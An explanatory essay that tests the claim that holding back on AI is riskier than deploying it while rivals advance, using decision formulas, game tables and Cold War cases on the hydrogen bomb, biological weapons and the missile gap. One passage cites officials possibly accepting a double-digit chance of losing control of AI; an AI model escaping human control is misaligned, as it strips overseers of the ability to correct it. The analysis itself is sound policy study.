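# Is holding back on AI riskier than deploying it while rivals advance?

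## The argument and what it assumes

The inaction argument is the claim that restricting one's own artificial intelligence (AI) while rivals advance is more dangerous than deploying it with safeguards. Defence officials raise it against limits on AI in weapons and military planning, and AI companies raise it against rules that would slow the release of new models. A restriction here means any ban, pause, rule on permitted uses, or delayed or limited release that a state or company imposes on itself. Supporters usually prefer responsible deployment, which means using a system with testing, human oversight and limits meant to keep its harms acceptable.

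When Americans make this argument, the rival is most often China, though a company can make the same argument about a competitor. The reasoning is older than AI, and political scientists developed most of the tools for analysing it during the Cold War, when they were studying nuclear weapons. Because the argument compares two dangers, proving only that AI is dangerous or only that a rival is ambitious does not settle whether it is right.

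### The case for deploying

Two US Army captains, Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, argue in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking". They reason that machine-learning systems improve with data, some of which comes only from use. Tesla put its driving software on public roads early and improved it with data its cars recorded, while more cautious firms held theirs back for fear of fatal accidents. They say China gathers data with little concern for privacy and brings new technology into service faster than the United States does. By their reasoning, an American official who turns down an immature system avoids an accident now but is more likely to face a better-equipped opponent later.

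After a mistaken strike, investigators can identify the system and the officer who relied on it, but there is seldom anyone to blame when a useful system arrives five years late. Officials who fear blame will therefore probably reject too many systems, and Smith and MacDonald are right that rejecting them is also risky.

Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, made a fuller case in *AI Is Already at War* (2023), which she also submitted to the US Senate as a statement. She argues that halting American AI progress would be a mistake, and is impossible anyway because the mathematics is public, the skills have spread and the commercial motive is strong. If China pulled ahead, she warns, it could run military operations at a tempo the United States could not match and do more damage to American networks and infrastructure. She therefore wants the Pentagon to adopt "responsible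 AI" faster, but with demanding tests. She also supports keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and urges talks with China. She discloses past or present advisory roles at two firms that make AI for the military, Shield AI and Rhombus Power.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), published in the *Washington Post*, adds the claim that falling behind in AI may be irreversible. During the Cold War, the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks AI is different because better AI helps to build the next generation, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 rests on a similar judgement that holding back is riskier than deploying.

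### Five premises

The argument combines five separate claims. "We" stands for whoever makes it, whether a government, an army or a company.

1. Rivals will advance whatever we do.
2. A rival's lead would do serious harm.
3. Our deployment would reduce that harm.
4. Our safeguards will hold under competitive pressure.
5. No third course, such as an agreement or a narrower limit, does better.

The cases in the sections that follow each test some of these premises, and few test all of them.

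Flournoy's reasons for thinking a halt impossible are good evidence that China can keep advancing, but weaker evidence that it would advance at the same speed whatever the United States did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that American racing could provoke one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they doubt that it is, and they point out that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

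The harm a rival's lead would do depends on the kind of lead. "Falling behind" can mean that a competitor's models are a few months better, or that a competitor might gain the power to disarm a nuclear state. The experts whom Rendall and colleagues survey disagree about whether a competitor could gain that power. Some fear that AI could locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, and others expect spies to erode any lead quickly.

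The argument assumes that our own deployment would help. This premise is easy to overlook, but it does not follow from the danger a rival poses. A system that predicts when aircraft need repair may put more aircraft in the air, while a targeting tool that soldiers distrust may add nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) describes risks in both underestimating and overestimating military AI, since a force that expects too much of a new technology can become overconfident and build in new weaknesses. A careless deployment could also leave a country further behind than a slow one because, as Flournoy argues, after a first serious failure on the battlefield, troops are unlikely to trust the technology and lawmakers are likely to suspend or prohibit it.

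Much of the doubt about safeguards comes from the supporters themselves. Flournoy wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon had yet to build the testing and evaluation processes that responsible adoption requires. Smith and MacDonald warn that nobody has time to question an algorithm's recommendation in the seconds before a strike, so human oversight is weakest when speed matters most. However, the Council on Foreign Relations article describes an experiment in which language models advising on international crises gave markedly fewer escalatory answers when instructed to be cautious or to consider de-escalation. This shows that a simple safeguard can work in a simulation, but not whether a commander who is losing would keep the instruction in place.

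Rendall and colleagues argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This creates a tension within the inaction argument, because a more frightening rival lead strengthens both the case for deploying AI and the case for dropping whatever slows deployment down.

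A British army memorandum of 1903 illustrates the last premise. It discussed a possible railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, and ranked three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. Under this ranking, building was the better choice for Britain. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noticed that the memorandum omitted a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds, and that this strongly biased the analysis.

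Modern versions of the argument can have the same gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the call to race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or will. All four concern the technology and the rival. The two philosophers grant them for the sake of argument and still reject racing, because it creates risks and passes over alternatives.

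### Comparing the two risks

A small formula makes the comparison explicit. Let q be the chance of a harmful rival lead if we hold back, and r the chance if we deploy. Let L be the loss such a lead would cause, and A the harm that our own deployment adds. Holding back has an expected loss of q × L. Deploying has an expected loss of r × L, plus A. Holding back is therefore worse only if

(q − r) × L > A

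All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. If q is 0.30, r is 0.20 and L is 100, deployment lowers the expected loss from a rival's lead by 10. If deployment adds 6 in other harm, it still reduces the total expected loss. But if competitive pressure weakens the safeguards and the added harm rises to 14, deployment increases the total, even though nothing about the rival has changed. The table also includes a narrower limit that bars only the riskiest uses, assuming this gives up a little of the protection and avoids most of the harm.

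| Choice | Chance of a harmful rival lead | Expected loss from that lead | Harm added by deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Deploy, safeguards hold | 0.20 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Deploy, safeguards erode | 0.20 | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Deploy, riskiest uses barred | 0.22 | 22 | 2 | 24 |

With these figures, deploying is better than holding back, but deploying without the limit is still a mistake. Someone who compares only the first two rows will miss that mistake.

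*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) works through a comparison of the same form. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. With L at 100, and assuming that an American success would shut China out, the gain from building is 20 and the added harm is 10. A state that cares only about its own survival will build. But the 20% is a forecast of what China will do, which depends partly on what China expects the United States to do. If an agreement brought that chance below 10%, the same state would do better to refrain.

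L is higher if, as Brose claims, a lost lead is permanent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead disputes the difference between q and r. Parrack argues that this difference may be small because the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI and so has room for pacing, a deliberate slowing of the rate at which capabilities improve.

The harm A is a marginal risk, meaning the risk our action adds to what would exist anyway. Companies often appeal to this. If one firm refuses to sell a system to an army and a competitor sells the same thing, the refusal prevents little harm, so A is close to zero. But the other side of the formula shrinks too, because the army gets the system either way and the first firm's sale does almost nothing to hold off a foreign rival.

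The formula also adds losses that fall on different people. A faulty targeting system may kill civilians in another country, while the loss from a rival's lead falls at home. A government that counts only its own citizens will get a smaller A.

### The security dilemma and two games

So far the argument has treated the rival's conduct as a fixed probability, but real rivals watch and respond. Jervis described the resulting problem as the security dilemma, in which many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. If deployment alarms a rival into moving faster, r rises. In the example above, an increase from 0.20 to 0.26 cuts the gain from 10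 to 4, and deployment becomes the worse choice even with working safeguards.

Jervis thought that leaders who overlook the security dilemma tend to see the other side's reaction as proof of aggression. He also described the opposite error, which counts in favor of the argument that holding back is riskier. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their conciliation helped to destroy Europe.

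Whether mutual restraint can last depends on which outcome each side most prefers. The tables below show two simple games that differ in this preference. Our payoff comes first, the rival's second, and higher is better. The prisoner's dilemma uses the values that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose to represent the case for racing.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
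| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We deploy | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, we get 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If the rival deploys, we get 2 by deploying and 0 by holding back. Deploying is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a player who is sure the other will hold back still gets more by deploying.

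The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts together will catch a stag, but one who runs after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. In the table, only the 3s and 4s swap places.

Stag hunt:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We deploy | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else, and deploys only out of fear that the other will. The decision depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back yields 4p on average, and deploying yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, give mutual restraint a value of 10, exploiting the other side 2, mutual racing 1 and being exploited 0. With their numbers, restraint is better when p is above one-ninth. The figures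 are only illustrations, but in general, the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the inaction argument is correct as far as self-interest goes, and only a change in the payoffs can help. In a stag hunt, acting on the same argument can produce the race it predicts, and inspections or other evidence of the rival's restraint may be enough to stop it. Which game a rivalry resembles depends partly on the facts and partly on what leaders believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds in a formal model that the answer depends on the cost of catastrophe and the size of the winner's advantage.

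Players in a prisoner's dilemma have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again indefinitely, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that this requires being able to tell cooperation from defection. It also requires future rounds, which Brose's unrecoverable lead would eliminate.

His claim also matters because Jervis thought that the harm a state suffers when exploited, the 0 in both tables, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does and then respond, but one that can't will defect even in a stag hunt, just as a starving hunter will take the rabbit however much he trusts his companions. Much of the disagreement between Brose and Parrack is about whether the United States could safely move second.

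Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because the same model can summarise reports or help plan a strike.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Governments have more than two options and seldom move at the same moment. The tables are most useful for exposing assumptions, such as that a rival would exploit any restraint it saw.

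### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ a great deal in what they give up.

| Restriction | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A whole class of systems, with no end date | Everything outside that class |
| Pause | Development or release, for a set time or until some condition holds | Use of existing systems, safety research |
| Rule on permitted uses | Particular uses of a system | All its other uses |
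| Delayed or limited release | General access | Testing, and use by selected people |
| Pacing | Part of the speed of improvement | Development at a slower rate |

A party can adopt any of these unilaterally, without a matching commitment from its rivals, or make it conditional on what they do. Critics often respond to proposals for conditional restraint as if they were proposals for unilateral restraint. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a serious objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a moratorium that takes effect only if China stops too, where the difficulty is checking that China has stopped.

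Narrow limits on AI may be easier to check than broad ones. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on arms control research, expect agreements to work best when inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from civilian work and when that activity is not integrated throughout the economy. They therefore consider a treaty on AI in general unlikely, but a treaty on superintelligence projects much more promising, because such projects would need very large data centres that other states could observe. They acknowledge that this prediction depends on training remaining concentrated in such data centres.

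Limiting some uses of AI is therefore different from doing nothing, and the formula can give a different result for each use. Flournoy's 2023 account describes a Pentagon that was already deciding use by use. It used AI to schedule repairs and search surveillance video, and US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, used it to help warn of movements of nuclear-armed missiles. But the Pentagon barred AI from nuclear command and control.

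## Two Cold War decisions: building the hydrogen bomb and giving up biological weapons

In January 1950 President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, largely because the Soviet Union could build one too. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting to see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union pursued both weapons, so the two cases give some idea of how much a rival's advance harmed the United States when it raced and when it held back.

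### The debate of 1949

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, which had ended a four-year American monopoly. The most ambitious response under consideration was the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In the Super, a fission bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so there was no natural limit to the weapon's power, though nobody yet knew how to make one work.

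The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Their General Advisory Committee, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October 1949. None of the eight members present was in favour, although they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. They proposed holding back only on this weapon, and the same report recommended battlefield atomic bombs, studies of how to expand production, and a test of "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

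Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the hydrogen bomb. They expected it to devastate 20 to 100 times the area that an existing atomic bomb could, and thought it "might become a weapon of genocide". They conceded that the Russians might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter them and that the United States could answer a Soviet attack with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that the American example would help to set limits on total war.

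The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong on principle and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. Fermi and Rabi thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by another power, so the pledge could work without inspectors. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

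David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman in his memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) that the five commissioners had split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. He and two colleagues opposed developing it for the time being. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. All five believed that the Russians could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the Americans. They also agreed that by 1956 it might let American forces destroy little more area than they could by making more fission bombs. Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal, observed that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed.

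Strauss disagreed about how easy the reversal would be. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he warned that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviet government might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe the renunciation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not, and that American abstention would not stop others from developing it.

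Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the fullest case for building the Super. He thought the scientists contradicted themselves by treating it as uniquely horrible while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs were an adequate reply to it. By his figures, matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 fission bombs. An attacker could use half a dozen Supers on the enemy's largest industrial areas and save hundreds of fission bombs for air and naval bases, leaving the victim much less able to hit back. This was a serious answer to the claim that the atomic stockpile was deterrent enough, because it described how the stockpile might fail to deter an attack.

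McMahon also rejected the pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi. Since 1946 the United States had insisted on strict international control of atomic weapons, and he saw no sense in accepting "a mere paper pledge" for a worse weapon. Advisers had told him that distant instruments would not pick up traces of fusion fuel after a test. Even if they did, he argued, the warning would be no use to a country that had fallen too far behind to catch up.

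### Seven minutes at the White House

Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. The three men met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

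Truman asked only about the first premise of the inaction argument, that the rival will advance whatever we do. His advisers had written at length on the separate questions of whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave the United States in real danger and whether an American one would reduce that danger, but he did not read the supporting analysis.

Truman played the decision down in public. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) directed the AEC "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. A secret order that March called for an all-out effort.

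Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam made the technical breakthrough in the spring of 1951, when they worked out how to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Most American experts reserve the name "true" hydrogen bomb for weapons of this kind, which designers can scale up almost without limit. The table lists the main tests, with dates and yields from Wellerstein and Geist (2017), *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, and the physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). A kiloton is the explosive equivalent of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons.

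| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | About 10 megatons | First Teller–Ulam device, some 80 tons and not a usable weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, RDS-6s | 400 kilotons | Layers of uranium and fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam design, readily adaptable for aircraft |
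| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage bomb like the Teller–Ulam design, tested at half power |

The 1953 Soviet bomb was about 20 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, but less powerful than King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that the United States had tested the previous November.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the layered bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his human rights work, thought the Soviet Union would have continued its hydrogen bomb program even if the United States had halted its own. In a 1989 passage translated in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken any American halt as either a trick or "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness".

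The chronology supports Sakharov's guess about how Soviet leaders would have reacted, though he was a young physicist in 1950 and made the guess four decades later. In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's announcement, Soviet officials assigned Sakharov and his teacher Igor Tamm to hydrogen bomb research. By that autumn Soviet physicists were working on two different designs. A detailed report from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had helped persuade Stalin to increase the effort.

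Within four days of Truman's directive, a high-level Soviet committee discussed how to advance the layered bomb, according to Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996). On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered theoretical, experimental and design work on it. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme, although the Soviet atomic success of the previous August may have done as much. The physicist Hans Bethe feared this kind of reaction, writing in 1952 that if the United States publicly intensified its efforts, it would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon".

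### York's case for waiting

York had been the first director of Livermore, the American weapons laboratory founded in 1952 with Teller's backing. His 1975 article, which he expanded into the book *The Advisors*, is compatible with Sakharov's view, though the two are usually set against each other. York assumed that the Russians would have ignored American restraint, and asked how much harm that restraint would have done.

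In York's imagined history, Truman follows all of the Oppenheimer committee's advice. The United States forgoes the Super but speeds up work on boosting and large fission bombs. The Russians test their layered bomb in August 1953, as they really did, and the United States detects the test and starts a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, a device like Mike would have been ready in April 1956. York thought it could have been ready as early as September 1955, because by 1953 the Americans would have had faster computers and test data on small fusion reactions. The real Soviet superbomb came between those dates, in November 1955. So in what York called the worst plausible case, the two countries would have reached the weapon within months of each other.

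York considered a later Soviet date more likely. Without Mike, the Russians would not have known that a much more powerful design existed, and they would have had no fallout from it to analyse. He guessed that their superbomb would then have slipped to 1957 or 1958, well after the American one.

Neither outcome looked dangerous to him, because it usually takes several years to go from a prototype to a large stockpile. The United States had more production capacity and many more bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (2012), puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones, and notes that the Americans also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. McMahon's scenario required a Soviet force large enough to cripple the American one in a few hours, and a first test would have left the Soviets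 far short of that.

York's reconstruction has some weak points. The Teller–Ulam idea emerged during calculations for George, a 1951 test that the United States had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had the idea without a crash programme, and there is no way to know. York would have to answer that a later programme would have found it just as quickly.

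Newer Russian sources also make York's optimistic scenario less likely. Wellerstein and Geist found that Soviet designers did not regard the layered bomb as a dead end. The designers had an enlarged version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons ready to test by August 1955, and shelved it only because they had a better design. The layered design also seems to have helped them find the two-stage one. They might therefore have reached the megaton range by 1955 without any hint from Mike. This weakens the 1957 or 1958 estimate much more than the worst case, in which York had already assumed a Soviet superbomb in 1955.

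Bundy found York persuasive technically but not politically. Any president who had renounced the weapon and then watched the Russians test one would have suffered terrible political damage, even if the country was safe. A government can be strong enough to wait but unable to explain this to voters, particularly when the relevant figures are secret. Even George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

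York makes a good case that delaying the hydrogen bomb by a few years would not have been a disaster. He is much less sure what the delay would have achieved. The best outcome he could imagine was that the bomb would arrive late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree to limit it, and he gave this much less than an even chance.

### The test ban nobody proposed

Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between his two options but should have had others, such as proposing a ban on large thermonuclear tests. No country could be sure it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and other countries could detect the test. The ban would therefore have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and it would have allowed theoretical research to continue. Fermi and Rabi had suggested most of this in 1949, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to elaborate.

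McMahon's technical objection proved wrong, at least for a bomb of the size the Russians tested in 1953. A panel that included Bethe and Fermi analysed the fallout from that test and identified "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". They could also estimate how much uranium the bomb contained. McMahon's other objection, that a warning is useless to a country too far behind, depends on how long catching up takes. By York's figures, the United States would have needed between two and three years, and would have had thousands of fission bombs for most of that time.

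Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. But a refusal would have done the United States little harm, since American theoretical work could have continued during the talks. A test ban could prevent the weapon only if it was agreed before either side tested a working device. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, made this point to Acheson in early 1952, when the programme already had too much momentum to stop.

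Winning the race to build the hydrogen bomb also created dangers. The Bravo test exploded with far more force than its designers expected, and Wellerstein counts it among the worst radiological accidents in American testing. Its fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, without making the decision depend on any Soviet response. He limited research to defensive work such as immunisation and asked the Pentagon for a plan to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He kept chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first.

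Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar, traced the decision to give up biological weapons in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). The official review found little military use for the weapons. Infections take days to disable people, which is too slow to stop an advancing army, and wind and sunlight make the results hard to predict. A contagious disease might also spread to the attacker's own side. Within the government, the Joint Chiefs were the main advocates of keeping some capability.

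Nixon put the case for deterrence more bluntly. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological weapons to threaten retaliation.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the administration, also worried that American research would show other countries how to make effective biological weapons. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few states could afford them, but biological weapons might one day kill on a similar scale for far less money. The United States therefore had more to lose than most countries from making biological weapons practical.

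The claim of low military value is the weakest of these reasons, because American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that germ clouds could cover very large areas. But the decision made sense even if the weapons worked well. Meselson's worry would then be more pressing, and the United States could still rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

### A treaty without inspectors

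The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union among its members. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

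The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so signing the treaty would take nothing more from it, even if other countries broke it. The Soviet leadership also signed, and at about the same time it began a large expansion of its own programme.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the most thorough account of the Soviet programme. It draws on interviews with former participants and papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee. In the early 1970s the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories that worked for the military. One of its aims was to genetically engineer strains not found in nature, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole Soviet programme employed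 about 60,000 people at its height. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent after an order to mobilise for war.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but outside scientists could not settle the matter for years. Meselson was among those who found the Soviet explanation plausible, until he led a team to the city in the early 1990s. The team's 1994 article in *Science* reported at least 66 deaths. The researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. Farm animals had died farther along the same line.

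President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. By then the West knew much more about the programme, mainly because Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain in 1989. For most of the preceding fifteen years, Western governments had badly underestimated the programme's size.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The most important records of the early 1970s decisions remain closed, so historians have had to infer motives from later documents and participants' memories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas stress the influence of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who persuaded the leadership that the new genetics would transform biological weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind after decades in which the party had suppressed genetics, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. Central Committee papers from the later 1980s,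 which the journalist David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009), show officials who knew they were breaking the treaty preparing to hide the work from foreign inspectors.

Many participants also believed the Americans were cheating. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a fraud. The US government may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that American counterintelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false information about a secret US biological weapons programme. If so, one part of the government was undermining another's reassurance. Nobody has shown how much the deception influenced Moscow, and Ovchinnikov's promises might have been enough without it.

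### Did the cheating harm the United States?

The Soviet Union never used the weapons against the United States, and the people its programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. There is no sign that the weapons won any concessions, and a secret arsenal cannot frighten an opponent who does not know it exists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the programme added nothing to Soviet security, despite its enormous cost.

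That was partly luck. In a major war, the Soviet military could have used diseases that American doctors had no way to treat. Nixon's threat of nuclear retaliation could deter an attack only if the victim would know who was responsible, and a disguised attack might have passed for a natural epidemic. After the Soviet Union collapsed, every country had to worry about its thousands of underpaid specialists and its collections of dangerous strains, and the United States paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant. So the cheating increased the danger to Americans, even though the worst did not happen.

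A continued American programme would probably not have stopped Soviet work on biological weapons, which began in the 1920s and continued through more than two decades in which the United States had its own programme. Soviet scientists who later believed that the American programme was still running took this as a reason to work harder. American biological weapons would also have added little to a deterrent that already included thousands of nuclear warheads. Vaccines, better intelligence and inspections would have helped more, and the renunciation allowed all of them.

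The case still gives some support to the inaction argument. Neither Nixon's example nor the treaty persuaded the Soviet leadership to stop developing biological weapons. Anyone who had justified the renunciation by predicting Soviet restraint would have been wrong.

### Why restraint was easier in 1969

The first premise, that the rival will advance regardless, fits both cases fairly well. The Soviet Union was working on each weapon before the American decision and continued afterward. Truman's question, "Can the Russians do it?", therefore could not settle the matter by itself. The answer would also have been yes if Nixon had asked it about biological weapons.

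The cases differ more on how much harm a rival's lead would do. The Oppenheimer committee and Nixon were both unafraid because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons it already had. In 1949 those were fission bombs, and the feared weapon was a far bigger bomb that might destroy them on the ground. By 1969 the United States had a large and varied thermonuclear arsenal that biological weapons could not disable. The hydrogen bomb made it easier to give up biological weapons. This counts somewhat in favour of Truman's decision, though York would reply that the fission stockpile of the 1950s was already enough.

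The third premise, that an American weapon would reduce the danger, was open to dispute for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and close to false for biological weapons in 1969. Hydrogen bombs could at least plausibly deter other hydrogen bombs. Biological weapons offered the United States almost no comparable deterrent, and developing them risked teaching poorer states how to make their own.

Safeguards failed for both nuclear and biological weapons. Experts ran the programmes behind Bravo and Sverdlovsk under tight military control, yet both accidents harmed people outside the programmes. Neither Truman nor Nixon seems to have given the risk of accidents much weight.

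No American official offered Moscow a ban on hydrogen bomb tests while a ban could still have kept the weapon from existing, even though such tests are among the easiest military activities to detect from abroad. Governments did sign a treaty against biological weapons, with no means of checking compliance and despite the fact that a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine institute. The United States could accept that treaty because its safety did not depend on Soviet compliance. An AI company or government that wants to know whether it can hold back alone might likewise ask what would happen to it if its rival cheated and it found out years later.

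## The missile gap and today's estimates of China's AI

The missile gap was a false alarm, unlike the Soviet hydrogen bomb and biological weapons programs, which existed when American presidents decided what to do about those weapons. Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials, senators and journalists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In mid-1961 it had four launchers. Some critics compare today's warnings about China's AI to this mistake.

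### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. That autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

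Meanwhile, the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, was studying how to protect American civilians from nuclear attack. It presented its findings to President Eisenhower in November in its *Report to the President* (1957), known as the Gaither report. The panel believed that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". It warned that by 1959 the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the core of the American deterrent, might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack.

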